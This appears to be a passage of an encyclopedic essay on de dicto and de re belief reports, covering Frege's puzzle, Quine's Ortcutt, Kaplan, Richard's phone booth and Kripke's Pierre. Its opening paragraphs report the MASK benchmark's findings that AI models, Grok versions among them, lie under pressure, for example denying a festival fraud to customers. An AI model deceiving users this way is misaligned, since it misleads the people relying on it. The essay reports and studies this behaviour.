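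They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. A model that is wrong about the festival in every setting has a false belief but hasn't lied. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Of the 30 models in the original study, none was openly honest in even half of the scenarios, and Grok 2 lied in 63% of them. Later progress was uneven. xAI, which makes Grok, reported a lying rate of 43% for Grok 4 and then, in November 2025, 49% for the reasoning version of its successor, Grok 4.1.

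These figures show that pressure changes what models say, but they may not all measure lying. The tests would miss a model that also misleads people in the neutral setting. They may also count role-play as lying, because some scenarios give the model a role, and a model that speaks as a publicist may be playing a part, like a model that speaks as Darwin. But an actor's audience knows that he is acting, while a customer who asks the festival's chatbot about fraud wants to know the answer. The chatbot's reply therefore looks like an assertion, if the chatbot can assert anything at all.

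The neutral answers are also better evidence of belief than they might seem. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities predict their bets and decisions quite well. A stricter version of MASK could use such decisions in place of the neutral questions. If a model denied the fraud to customers but advised an investor to stay away from the festival, the denial would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

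## Two ways to report a belief: de dicto and de re

People who agree about everything in a believer's mind can still disagree about which reports of it are true. Whether the believer is a person or a chatbot, the reporter has to choose words for the things the belief is about. In a *de dicto* report, those words reflect how the believer thinks of the thing, so using another name for it may make the report false. In a *de re* report, the words only identify the thing, so any correct description of it works. *The de dicto/de re Ambiguity* (Grano 2021) gives the example "Beatrix wants to marry a plumber," which can mean that she wants her husband to be a plumber, or that she wants to marry a particular man who is a plumber, whether or not she knows that he is one.

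### Lois Lane and Frege's puzzle

Gottlob Frege raised the underlying puzzle in 1892. Philosophers now usually explain it with the Superman stories, treated as fact. Lois Lane admires Superman and works with a reporter called Clark Kent, and she doesn't know that they are the same man. The following inference then seems to go wrong:

1. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
2. Superman is Clark Kent.
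3. Therefore, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Outside belief reports, swapping two names for the same person doesn't change whether a sentence is true. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, whatever Lois thinks. But in the report of Lois's belief, the swap seems to turn a truth into a falsehood.

Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out, this explains only why she doesn't draw the conclusion herself. It can't explain how the inference led from two truths to a falsehood, because neither premise is about whether she knows they are the same person.

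There is also an argument that the conclusion must be false. Lois sincerely accepts the sentence "Clark Kent cannot fly", so by the principle of Disquotation she believes that he can't. If she also believed that he can, she would believe a contradiction, yet she is perfectly rational and only lacks a piece of information.

Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a bearer. The sense is a mode of presentation, a way of thinking of the bearer, and "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses. He held that after "believes that" a name refers to its sense instead of its bearer. The two names therefore refer to different things in the premise and the conclusion, so swapping them may not preserve truth.

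The main problem with this answer is that reporters often use words that don't match the believer's way of thinking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Alice doesn't think of Bob as "I". Many people can also share this belief about Bob, though each thinks of him differently. Fregeans can reply that the believer's way of thinking only has to be suitably related to the reporter's words, but then they have to explain which relations are suitable.

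Direct-reference theorists hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence means. On the simplest version of this view, the inference is valid. Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, though she wouldn't put it that way. Many defenders add that under one guise she believes he can fly, and under another she believes he can't, which is why she isn't irrational. So they still need modes of presentation to describe her mind, but they leave them out of the meaning of the report. The problem is that this view makes "Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent can fly" false, although nearly everyone who knows the story would accept that sentence.

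Someone who first rejects the conclusion that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly may accept it if told, "She does believe it, she just wouldn't say it like that." One explanation is that the conclusion is ambiguous. It is false when read de dicto, but its de re reading, that Clark Kent is someone who Lois believes can fly, sounds much more acceptable.

### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

Philosophers have often tried to explain the two readings by the order of the words in a logical formula. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) considers "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which could mean either of these:

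Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)

∃x (Ralph believes: x is a spy)

The quantifier ∃x means "there is at least one x such that". If it comes after "believes", the formula means that Ralph thinks there are spies, and if it comes before, the formula means that there is a particular person who Ralph thinks is a spy. Quine called the difference "vast", since most people believe that there are spies without suspecting anyone.

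In *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, Aloni explains the formulas in terms of the possibilities that a believer leaves open. Suppose Ralph leaves open just three. In one, Ann is the only spy, in another Bert is, and in the last Carla is. All three contain a spy, so Ralph believes that there are spies. But nobody is a spy in all three, so there is no one he believes to be a spy. If he then catches Bert photographing a naval base and rules out the other two possibilities, both formulas are true.

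Quine thought the formula with the quantifier outside was nonsense, and he told a story to show why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks the man is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired man, respected in the community, whom he once saw at the beach. He is sure this man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

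For the formula to be true, somebody must satisfy the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy". Whether a person satisfies a condition doesn't depend on how anyone describes him. Yet Ortcutt seems to satisfy this one when described as the man in the brown hat, but not when described as the man at the beach. Quine concluded that it made no sense to ask whether Ortcutt himself satisfied it.

Quine could have said that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy, however anyone describes Ortcutt. But Ralph sincerely says, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy," so he would be denying the sentence "Bernard J. Ortcutt is a spy" while believing what it expresses. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, points out that Quine's argument depends on ruling this out and that Quine gave no reason to. A direct-reference theorist would accept that Ralph can do both, as in the case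 of Lois.

Quine still wanted to be able to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. He considered giving "believes" two senses but, as Crawford notes, dropped the idea after a paragraph. Instead he let belief relate different numbers of things. It can relate a believer to a proposition, or it can relate a believer, a property and an object:

Believes (Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt)

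Ortcutt has his own place in this relation, outside the part that specifies what Ralph thinks about him. Any name for Ortcutt will therefore do, and a quantifier can replace the name without trouble. Quine's verdicts on the story were:

| Report | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | True |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | False |
| Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt | True |
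| Ralph believes not being a spy of Ortcutt | True |
| Ralph believes being both a spy and not a spy of Ortcutt | Doesn't follow |

Ralph is not being irrational, because he never puts the two opinions together.

Aloni's explanation in terms of possibilities makes sense of the formula that Quine rejected, but its simplest version can't describe Ralph's mistake. It treats x as the same individual in every possibility, which implies that nobody can take one man for two. To fix this, Aloni makes the truth of a report depend on which ways of identifying people are in use in the conversation. "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" could then be true when people are discussing the man in the hat and false when they are discussing the man at the beach.

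### Three meanings of "de re"

Philosophers have drawn the distinction in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three:

- **Syntactic:** a report is de re if a pronoun or variable after "believes" gets its reference from an expression before it, as in "Bill is such that Sally believes that he is happy".
- **By substitution:** a report is de re if replacing a name or description with another for the same thing never changes whether the report is true.
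- **Metaphysical:** a report is de re with respect to an object if it directly attributes a property to that object, such as the property of being someone Sally believes to be happy.

"Sally believes that Bill is happy" is syntactically de dicto, because "Bill" comes after "believes" and doesn't depend on anything before it. On the simple direct-reference view, it is de re in the other two senses, because replacing "Bill" with another name for him wouldn't change whether the sentence is true, and because the sentence attributes a property to Bill himself. A Fregean would call it de dicto in all three senses, because the sentence is about a way of thinking of Bill and involves him only indirectly. So two people who agree about the sentence's grammar may still disagree about whether it is de re, because they disagree about how names work.

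### When a description can move outside the belief

Exportation is the step from a belief that the F is G to a belief, about the F, that it is G:

Ralph believes that the F is G.

Therefore, the F is such that Ralph believes that it is G.

The step from a de dicto report to a de re one sometimes seems fine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brenda watches Bill enjoying himself at Disneyland, where he is the only visitor, and believes that the person at Disneyland is happy. It is natural to conclude that she believes Bill to be happy. Sally, who has never seen Bill, has worked out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that anyone there must be happy. She also believes that the person at Disneyland is happy, but it seems wrong to say that she has a belief about Bill.

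Quine thought that exportation was generally valid. Kaplan (1968) showed in *Quantifying In* that this would undo Quine's own contrast between believing that there are spies and believing of a particular person that he or she is a spy. Suppose Ralph thinks that there are spies and that no two are the same height. He concludes that one of them is the shortest, and that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is in fact one shortest spy, exportation lets us infer that Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy. Yet Ralph's reasoning gives him no idea who the person is, and Kaplan remarks that it would hardly interest the FBI.

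Aloni lets a description move outside the belief only if it picks out the same individual in reality and in every possibility the believer leaves open. Roughly, the believer has to know who fits the description. If Ralph thinks there is only one spy, who could be Ann, Bert or Carla, "the shortest spy" picks out a different person in each possibility, so it has to stay inside the belief.

Kaplan's own solution was to define belief about an object in terms of the believer's names for it:

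∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) and Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

Here α is a name in a broad sense that includes descriptions, and R means that α represents Ortcutt to Ralph. For that to be so, α must meet three requirements:

- It must denote Ortcutt, so a description has to fit him.
- It must be a name *of* Ortcutt for Ralph, which means that Ortcutt must have played the right part in how Ralph came to have it.
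- It must be vivid enough. A vivid name is a rich collection of images, names and partial descriptions that gives someone a major role in the "inner story" made up of what Ralph believes.

Kaplan explained the causal requirement by analogy with pictures. A photograph of one twin resembles both twins but is a picture of only the one who stood in front of the camera. "The shortest spy" is like a drawing that happens to resemble somebody the artist has never encountered. The description fits a particular person, but that person had no part in how Ralph formed it. Under the same requirement, people can't gain beliefs about the first child born in the twenty-second century just by naming that child "Newman 1".

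Kaplan needed vividness for a different kind of case. When Sherlock Holmes examines a victim, the description "the murderer" fits the culprit and has the right causal history, since the crime led Holmes to form it. But Holmes doesn't yet suspect anyone in particular. As he gathers evidence, his idea of the murderer may become vivid enough that there is someone he believes to be the murderer. Kaplan accepted that vividness comes in degrees and depends partly on people's interests, so there may be no exact moment when this happens.

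Kaplan's definition can also express something that Quine's relation can't. Suppose that Ralph begins to have doubts about the man at the beach and suspends judgement about him, while still thinking that the man in the brown hat is a spy. If both ways of thinking are vivid enough, "Ralph doesn't believe Ortcutt to be a spy" now has two readings:

∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) and not: Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

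not: ∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) and Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

The formula that begins with ∃α is true, because Ralph has a name for Ortcutt, "the man at the beach", under which he hasn't concluded that Ortcutt is a spy. The formula that begins with "not" is false, because Ralph has concluded that Ortcutt is a spy under another name, "the man in the brown hat". Quine's relation leaves out the names, so it can't distinguish these readings.

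### Whether any description is enough

Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Roderick Chisholm, let people export any description that fits something. Sosa relied on military examples, such as the soldiers' report that their commander wants Shorty to go first. If such reports are true, it seems that a person can have beliefs about someone he couldn't identify. The drawback is having to accept that Ralph has a belief about the shortest spy.

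Kripke answered with the case of a child who points at a stuffed toy and asks if it is a goose. The mother says, "No, it's a duck." Her reply is natural, but the toy is not really a duck. Similarly, soldiers can find it natural to say that the commander wants Shorty to go first even if it isn't strictly true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because Shorty's going first would satisfy the commander's wish. This might also explain why the report about the shortest spy sounds odd, since soldiers need to know who has to move to carry out the wish, but nobody needs to do anything about Ralph's belief.

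The dispute also concerns what it takes to have a singular belief, which is a belief about one particular object instead of whatever fits a description. Many philosophers think that this requires acquaintance, meaning some causal or epistemic contact with the object. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, sets out three claims that conflict with ordinary reports when taken together:

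- A report that names an object in its that-clause is true only if the believer believes a content about that very object.
- Believing such a content is enough for having a singular thought about the object.
- Having a singular thought about an object requires acquaintance with it.

In Openshaw's example, the Queen decides to give a medal for heroism to the best-performing British spy on one of six continents and leaves the choice to her assistant, M. M picks Asia by rolling a die and finds that the best spy there is Bond. M tells the Queen only that a spy has been selected. At the ceremony, which the Queen doesn't attend, M says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." M's report seems true, but the Queen has had no contact with Bond and has never heard his name.

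John Hawthorne and David Manley concluded from such cases that singular thought doesn't require acquaintance. Openshaw replies that their argument would prove too much. Suppose that Alice, who has never met or heard of any philosopher, writes in a blog post that all philosophers are doing worthless work. Phyllis, a philosopher, reads it and says, "Alice believes that I am doing worthless work." Phyllis seems to be right. If her report requires Alice to have a singular thought about her, then almost no difference remains between thinking about a cat in the room and thinking about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was.

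Openshaw therefore keeps the acquaintance requirement and rejects the assumed connection between reports and thoughts. Blumberg and Lederman's distinction between the mental relation and what "believes" expresses in a conversation supports this diagnosis, which seems the better one. If the die had selected Africa, M would have named another spy at the ceremony, and her report would have seemed just as true. It is hard to believe that the roll of a die the Queen never saw determined which spy she was thinking about. Even externalists usually appeal to the believer's surroundings, her dealings with things, or the speakers from whom she learned her words, and none of these connects the Queen with Bond in particular.

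Other philosophers deny that M's report is literally true, or hold that what counts as acquaintance varies from one conversation to another. Whichever reply is best, a true de re report is poor evidence of how much the believer knows about the object.

### The reporter's description, but no particular object

The two formulas for "someone is a spy" combine two independent choices. One is whether the believer has a particular object in mind, and the other is whether the description of it belongs to the believer or only to the reporter. The linguist Janet Dean Fodor (1970), in *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, treated these as separate ambiguities, which allowed a third reading.

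A common example, adapted from one of hers, is "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's". According to Pross, in *Fodor's puzzle and the semantics of attitude reports*, Adrian has decided what kind of jacket to buy but has no idea that Malte's is just like it. There needn't be a particular jacket in a shop that he wants, so the usual de re reading is false. The de dicto reading is false too, because matching Malte is no part of what Adrian wants. Yet somebody who knows Malte's jacket can truly use the sentence to tell a friend what Adrian is looking for. The two choices give four combinations:

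| | Adrian wants one particular jacket | Any jacket of the right kind will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the reporter thinks of it as like Malte's | De re reading | Third reading |
| Adrian thinks of it as like Malte's | Disputed as a separate reading | De dicto reading |

Beliefs can work in the same way. Suppose Ralph believes that one of the three men in the back room is a spy, but he has no idea which. He also doesn't know that the men are Fred's cousins. Fred can still say, "Ralph believes that one of my cousins is a spy".

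One way to allow for the third reading is to keep the quantifier inside "wants" but apply "like Malte's" to jackets as they actually are. This works if the shops are full of such jackets. It has trouble if Malte's is the only one and Adrian wants a tailor to make him one like it, because then no other actual jacket fits the description. Pross argues that no existing proposal solves the puzzle in general, and that the story about Adrian allows several distinct readings.

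### Which reports people accept

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own judgement about which of these reports are true. Zhang and Davidson (2024) instead asked English speakers in the United States, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*. In three experiments, each participant read four short stories and rated a belief report about each on a five-point scale from "highly disagree" to "highly agree". The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions or did badly on the control sentences.

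In one story, Julie is judging a poetry competition and reads a poem about the ocean that she believes will win. She has heard that Nicole, a famous poet, submitted a poem about the ocean, so she concludes that Nicole wrote it. In fact Elizabeth, a lesser-known poet, did. In the first experiment, people rated either "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition" or the same sentence with "Elizabeth's poem". The report with "Nicole's" matches how Julie thinks of the poem, while the report with "Elizabeth's" is true only if people read it de re.

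People overwhelmingly accepted reports like the one about Nicole's poem. Each participant rated two, and nobody chose "highly disagree" for either. Opinions about the de re reports were split. "Highly agree" was still the most common answer, but about a quarter of the ratings were "highly disagree". Only 15 of the 51 people in the analysis highly agreed with both de re reports, and five highly disagreed with both.

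Zhang and Davidson suspected that Julie's mistake was causing the trouble. For the second experiment, they changed the stories so that she had no false belief about who wrote the poem. In one version, she doesn't know the author of the poem she admires, which is in fact Elizabeth's. In the other, she has no particular poem in mind but thinks that whichever one Elizabeth submitted will win. Most people highly agreed that Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win, whichever version they had read. The third experiment directly compared a Julie who doesn't know the author with one who thinks it is Nicole:

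| Experiment | People analysed | Comparison | Estimated difference in agreement (plausible range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 | "Nicole's poem" against "Elizabeth's poem", when Julie thinks Nicole wrote it | 1.66 (0.16 to 3.12), favouring "Nicole's poem" |
| 2 | 60 | "Elizabeth's poem", when Julie means whichever poem Elizabeth submitted, against when she doesn't know who wrote the one she admires | 0.83 (−0.18 to 1.76), no clear difference |
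| 3 | 54 | "Elizabeth's poem", when Julie doesn't know the author, against when she thinks it is Nicole | 1.21 (0.15 to 2.71), favouring the story in which she doesn't know |

The differences are on a statistical model's underlying scale, not on the five-point scale. In the third experiment, nine people highly disagreed with both de re reports when the believer was mistaken, but one did when the believer merely lacked the information.

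Zhang and Davidson suggest that the two descriptions compete. The words "Julie believes that" lead readers to expect a description from Julie's point of view, such as "Nicole's poem". "Elizabeth's poem" makes them switch to the point of view of someone who knows who wrote it. The switch is easier when Julie has no idea who wrote the poem, because there is no competing description.

This explanation is plausible but tentative, since the researchers didn't measure how people processed the sentences. The effect was also clear in only two of the four stories in the first experiment, and a story about who had sent a gift showed no sign of it in either experiment that tested for it. The popularity of "Nicole's poem" doesn't settle whether the disputed combination in the table about Adrian is a separate reading, because Julie also believes, in the ordinary de dicto way, that the poem Nicole wrote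 will win.

Direct-reference theorists could use these results to explain the case of Lois. They can say that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true but sounds false because "Superman" better matches her point of view. A Fregean can answer that people who reject the sentence are reading it de dicto and are right to reject it. Zhang and Davidson asked people how much they agreed with a report, not how they understood it, and used descriptions instead of swapping two names for one person, so their data fit both answers. Their participants also knew from the story who had written the poem, whereas a real-life reporter may be as mistaken about that as Julie.

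## When the reporter does not know who is who

Lois Lane doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, but the people who report her beliefs usually do, so they can pick the name that suits her point of view. A reporter who mistakes one person for two can't do this. He may accept one report and reject another without realising that both describe the same believer, who may even be himself.

### The man at the window

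Richard (1983), in *Direct Reference and Ascriptions of Belief*, described a man, call him Adam, who is on the phone to a woman called Beth. Through his window he sees a woman in a phone booth across the street and a runaway steamroller heading for her. She is Beth, but Adam doesn't realise this. He waves at the woman in the booth and says nothing into the phone.

Adam would sincerely say of the woman he can see, "I believe that she is in danger". He would refuse to say into the phone, "I believe that you are in danger". Most people would agree with him about both sentences. Richard argued that they would be wrong about the one he refuses to say. The argument assumes that Adam is the only man watching Beth:

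1. Adam can truly say, pointing at the booth, "I believe that she is in danger."
2. So Beth can truly say, "The man watching me believes that I am in danger." She could even say it into the phone.
3. If Adam heard her, he could truly agree: "The man watching you believes that you are in danger."
4. "I am the man watching you" would also be true if Adam said it into the phone, though he would deny it.
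5. Therefore, "I believe that you are in danger" would be true if Adam said it into the phone.

But Adam denies that he believes this, and he is rational, speaks good English and has thought about the matter. If his denial shows what he doesn't believe, then "I do not believe that you are in danger" is also true, which contradicts line 5.

Lines 3 and 5 have the same speaker, the same listener and the same that-clause, word for word. They differ only in how Adam refers to the believer, as "the man watching you" or as "I". Frege's explanation of the Lois case doesn't apply here, because he thought that names change their reference only after "believes that". Anyone who attributes such puzzles to the that-clause alone must therefore accept line 5 if they accept line 3. They must then also admit that a report can seem plainly false but be true, as direct-reference theorists say of "Lois believes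 that Clark Kent can fly".

A Fregean can reply that line 3 is a de re report, since Adam is only echoing Beth and her "I" never reflected his way of thinking of her. Line 5 is then true if read de re, and Adam's denial is true if read de dicto, which removes the contradiction. But the Fregean still has to explain why people tend to read "that you are in danger" de re after "the man watching you" and de dicto after "I".

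### True but misleading

Richard himself held in 1983 that line 5 is true. Following David Kaplan and John Perry, he held that a person believes a proposition under the meaning of some sentence. Adam believes that Beth is in danger under the meaning of "she is in danger" but not under that of "you are in danger". Richard thought that believing the proposition in one such way was enough to make a report as simple as line 5 true.

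He argued that the report seems false because listeners combine it with other reports. Adam obviously believes that he is talking to the woman on the phone. If he added that he believes she is in danger, both reports would be true, but listeners would wrongly conclude that he believes he is talking to someone in danger.

Richard did not explain every case in this way. He contrasted two longer reports, which Adam might make into the phone while pointing at the booth:

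- "I believe that I can tell you about her danger by phone."
- "I believe that I can tell her about her danger by phone."

Both that-clauses mention Beth twice, so for a direct-reference theorist they express the same proposition. Yet Richard held that the report with "you" is true and the report that repeats "her" is false. Replacing the words for Beth with variables shows why. The report that repeats "her" yields "I can tell x about x's danger", and there is nobody Adam thinks he can tell about her own danger by phone. The report with "you" yields only "I can tell x about y's danger". Richard therefore gave two conditions for a report to be true. The believer must believe the proposition under some meaning, and in doing so must attribute to things every property the report implies he attributes to them.

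His argument about line 5 doesn't extend to the longer reports. Beth can't truly say, "The man watching me believes that he can tell me about my danger by phone", because that too implies that Adam thinks he can warn someone in danger by phone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for pragmatic explanations of why true reports seem false. On Paul Grice's standard account, listeners work out what a speaker suggests from what the speaker literally says, so at some level they would have to know that the two differ. Yet people who reject "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" don't think of it as a true but unhelpful remark. Adam would likewise call line 5 false.

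Stephen Schiffer added a problem about informed reporters. Most people who know the Superman stories believe that Lois believes Superman can fly, and that she doesn't believe Clark Kent can. If "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same proposition, these people believe a contradiction about Lois. Lois's own contradictory beliefs are excusable because she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, but these people do know.

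### Referring to an idea in someone's head

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, accept the ordinary verdicts and look for a different fault in Richard's argument. They treat a belief as a particular state in one person's head that contains a "notion" of each thing the belief is about. Adam has two unconnected notions of Beth, one formed by seeing her through the window and the other associated with the phone call. Only the notion from the window is part of a belief that she is in danger, and that belief makes him wave.

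On their view, a reporter refers to such a notion without using any word for it. People often leave out part of what they are talking about. "It is raining" is about some place, which the speaker needn't name. A change of wording can also change the thing left out. If someone in Palo Alto tells a friend in London by phone that it is exactly 11 a.m., the friend will take this to be about Palo Alto. If the caller had said 8 p.m., the friend would have taken it to be about London. For a report involving one notion, n, Crimmins and Perry's condition is roughly:

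"X believes that p" is true if and only if ∃b (b is a belief of X, b has the content p, and b involves n)

This gives the following verdicts on what Adam might say:

| Adam's words | Notion he is talking about | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I believe that she is in danger" | The one from the window | True |
| "I believe that you are in danger" | The one from the phone call | False |
| "The man watching you believes that you are in danger" | The one from the window | True |

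The phone notion comes in because of what Crimmins and Perry call the principle of self-ascription. Someone who says "I believe that you..." is talking about the notion connected with his own use of "you". When Adam speaks of "the man watching you", he is talking about whichever notion explains that man's waving. Line 5 doesn't follow from lines 3 and 4 because replacing "the man watching you" with "I" changes which notion the sentence is about.

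Self-ascription can't be the whole explanation, though, because similar cases arise without the word "I", as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Suppose Carol, standing in the street, knows that Beth is in the booth, on the phone to their friend Adam, and sees a man waving from a window without recognising him as Adam. She might say, "The man in the window believes that Beth is in danger", but deny that Adam believes it, since he would surely have told Beth. Crimmins and Perry could say that the name "Adam" directs attention to the notion connected with the call. But intuitions about Carol are less firm. A bystander who recognised Adam might tell her that she was wrong about him, which would favour Richard's answer.

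If Crimmins and Perry are right about such cases, people can't always infer from "X believes that S" and "X is Y" that Y believes that S. They accept this, and even accept that "X believes that S" doesn't always follow from the same sentence said on another occasion, because the speaker may then be talking about another notion. So a person who repeats a true report word for word may say something false.

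Other philosophers object to the idea that a speaker can refer to something without using a word for it. Given enough context, a speaker could use "2 + 2 = 4" to tell someone that she is going to the shop, but the sentence still wouldn't mean that. To distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker communicates with it, these philosophers require every part of the meaning to correspond to something in the sentence. Crimmins and Perry's best defence is the rain example, since "it is raining" seems neither true nor false until listeners know which place the speaker means.

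A reporter may also try to talk about a notion that doesn't exist. Crimmins and Perry give the example of a blind man facing a distant building. Someone who doesn't know he is blind says, "He believes that that building is far away." The man has no notion of the building from sight, so they say that, strictly speaking, the reporter has made no claim, even though a listener who answers "He doesn't believe that" says something true.

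### Whether "believes" shifts with the conversation

Richard later gave up the pragmatic answer and proposed in 1990 that "believes" expresses different relations in different conversations, much as "I" refers to different people depending on who says it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view, a report is true if the reporter's sentence is an acceptable translation of something in the believer's mind, and the rules for translating vary between conversations. In a typical conversation about Lois, "Superman is strong" can translate one of her thoughts, but "Clark Kent is strong" can't.

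The apparent contradiction in the phone-booth case then comes from a change of standards. People let "you are in danger" translate Adam's thought about the woman in the booth when they accept line 3, but not when they judge that he doesn't believe the woman on the phone is in danger. These judgments don't contradict each other, just as Benny's "I am hungry" doesn't contradict Paula's "I am not hungry". Under either standard, lines 3 and 5 have the same truth value, so Richard can keep the principle that it doesn't matter how a reporter refers to the believer.

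But Adam has no reason to change his standards, and he doesn't notice any change. He thinks he is describing two men in one continuous conversation. People can overlook changes in what their words express, but Richard needs a reason to think one happened here, apart from the fact that it would remove the contradiction.

Sider (1995), in *Three Problems for Richard's Theory of Belief Ascription*, and Scott Soames raised a more technical problem. Different believers often need different translations. Suppose Lois points at a picture of the criminal Lex Luthor and reports beliefs about him. She thinks Superman has met Luthor and Clark Kent knows of him only from newspapers. So when she says "Superman believes that he is evil", she means "he" to stand for a way of thinking of Luthor by sight, and when she says "Clark Kent believes that he is evil", for a way of thinking of him as a notorious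 criminal. Without knowing it, she has set two incompatible rules for translating one man's thoughts. No translation can follow both, so on Richard's theory all her reports of this kind are false, even "Superman believes that he is identical to himself".

Richard replied that when rules conflict, a report is true if it is true under every way of resolving the conflict. This makes the trivial report about identity true, but the philosopher Michael Nelson objected that it still makes some reports false that seem true. Suppose Superman has never connected the man he has met with the man in the newspapers, and considers only the man he has met to be evil. Lois's report about Superman then seems right, but it is true only if the rule about sight takes precedence, so by Richard's test it is false.

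Richard could avoid the conflict by attaching each rule to a name for the believer instead of to the man himself. But then replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" before "believes" could change whether a report is true, which is the consequence he wanted to avoid. Crimmins and Perry already accept that consequence, so they can let Lois talk about one notion when she says "Superman" and another when she says "Clark Kent". Their account seems better for a reporter who is confused about who is who, though it makes belief reports much less safe to reason with.

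### Pierre and Paderewski

Even a reporter who knows who is who may not know what to say. Saul Kripke showed this in 1979 with two cases in which nobody substitutes one name for another. He relied on the principle of Disquotation, that people believe what they sincerely and competently accept, and the principle of Translation, that a true sentence remains true when translated into another language.

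1. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears good things about a city called Londres and accepts "Londres est jolie".
2. By Disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By Translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.
4. Pierre moves to a dreary part of London and picks up English from the people around him. He never learns that "London" translates "Londres", and he accepts "London is not pretty".
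5. By Disquotation, "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" is true.

Pierre hasn't changed his mind about the city he heard of in France, so lines 3 and 5 are true at the same time. He seems to believe a contradiction, yet he could not discover the conflict by thinking harder. If his refusal to accept "London is pretty" also shows that he doesn't believe it, the reporter has to say both that Pierre believes London is pretty and that he doesn't, so the report itself is contradictory.

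To show that translation didn't cause the problem, Kripke described Peter, who has come across a pianist named Paderewski and a politician named Paderewski and wrongly thinks they are two men. Suppose Peter accepts "Paderewski plays the piano" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the politician. The same contradictions arise in one language with one name. Kripke concluded that direct-reference theory isn't responsible for Frege's puzzle, since similar problems arise without it. The case is also a problem for a Fregean who gives each name a single sense shared by all speakers of the language. Peter uses the ordinary name "Paderewski" both times, so its sense can't explain why he gives different answers.

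Crimmins and Perry reject both of Kripke's principles as he stated them, because the principles treat a sentence as simply true or false. On their view, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a discussion of the stories he heard in France and false in a discussion of his new home. Asking whether he believes it without saying which notion is in question is like asking whether it is raining without having any place in mind. Richard's later view gives a similar answer. It is more convincing here than in the phone-booth case because this reporter, knowing that Pierre thinks of London in two ways, can change standards deliberately.

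A well-informed reporter can still say that Pierre thinks the city he heard about in France is pretty, thinks the city he lives in is not, and hasn't realised that they are the same city. This description seems to leave out nothing important, but she still has no plain yes or no answer to the question "Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?"

### Reports that use the reporter's own information

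Reporters sometimes add information that the believer lacks, as Jane did when she applied Pete's view about six-year-olds and tennis to Ann, whom he has never heard of. The first version of Blumberg and Lederman's rule for such reports is:

"X believes that p" is true if and only if B ∩ Q ⊆ p

B is the set of possibilities that X leaves open. Q is the set of possibilities that fit the true answer to some question at issue in the conversation. The report is true if p holds in every possibility that belongs to both sets. In the hospital case, the doctor leaves open both that Fred has type AB and should avoid gluten, and that he has type O and should eat it. If Fred has type AB, Q excludes the possibilities in which he has type O. He should avoid gluten in all the possibilities that remain in B, so "The doctor thinks Fred shouldn't eat gluten" is true. If he has type O, the report is false.

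This version fails when the believer is wrong about the answer. Suppose Pete thinks that a boy called Jonny is the only six-year-old. Then he leaves open no possibility in which Ann is six, so B ∩ Q is empty. Any p holds in every member of an empty set, so the rule would make it true that Pete believes Ann is an extraterrestrial. Blumberg and Lederman therefore replace B ∩ Q with the possibilities that Pete would leave open if he revised his beliefs to include the true answer. After that revision, he would think that Ann could learn tennis too, but not that she came from another planet.

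Suppose Pete knows of Ann but thinks she is five, and believes that only six-year-olds can learn in ten lessons. If asked, he would say that Ann can't. Surprisingly, the revised rule still counts "Pete believes Ann can learn in ten lessons" as true when the question at issue is whether she is six, and counts "Pete believes Ann cannot learn in ten lessons" as false in that conversation. Blumberg and Lederman considered counting both as true, but that would violate the principle that anyone who believes p and believes q believes p and q, which they preferred to keep. The result is hard to accept because Jane could say that Pete would think Ann could learn if he knew her age, and it is unclear why she should be allowed to leave out the "if".

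Reporters can't attribute everything that follows from the added information. For instance, they can't say that Pete believes Ann is six. Blumberg and Lederman explain that these reports are meant to convey how the believer is disposed to think, and this one would convey nothing about Pete. They use the same idea to explain a difference between beliefs and dreams. Suppose John thinks that whoever is reviewing his paper is a bald man in his nineties, but the reviewer is Bill, who is in his twenties. A colleague who knows this can say, "John thinks that Bill is a bald man in his 90s". If John had only dreamed this about his reviewer, it would be wrong to say he dreamed it about Bill. A dream is a conscious episode, and reports of dreams don't usually cover what someone would have dreamed if he had known more.

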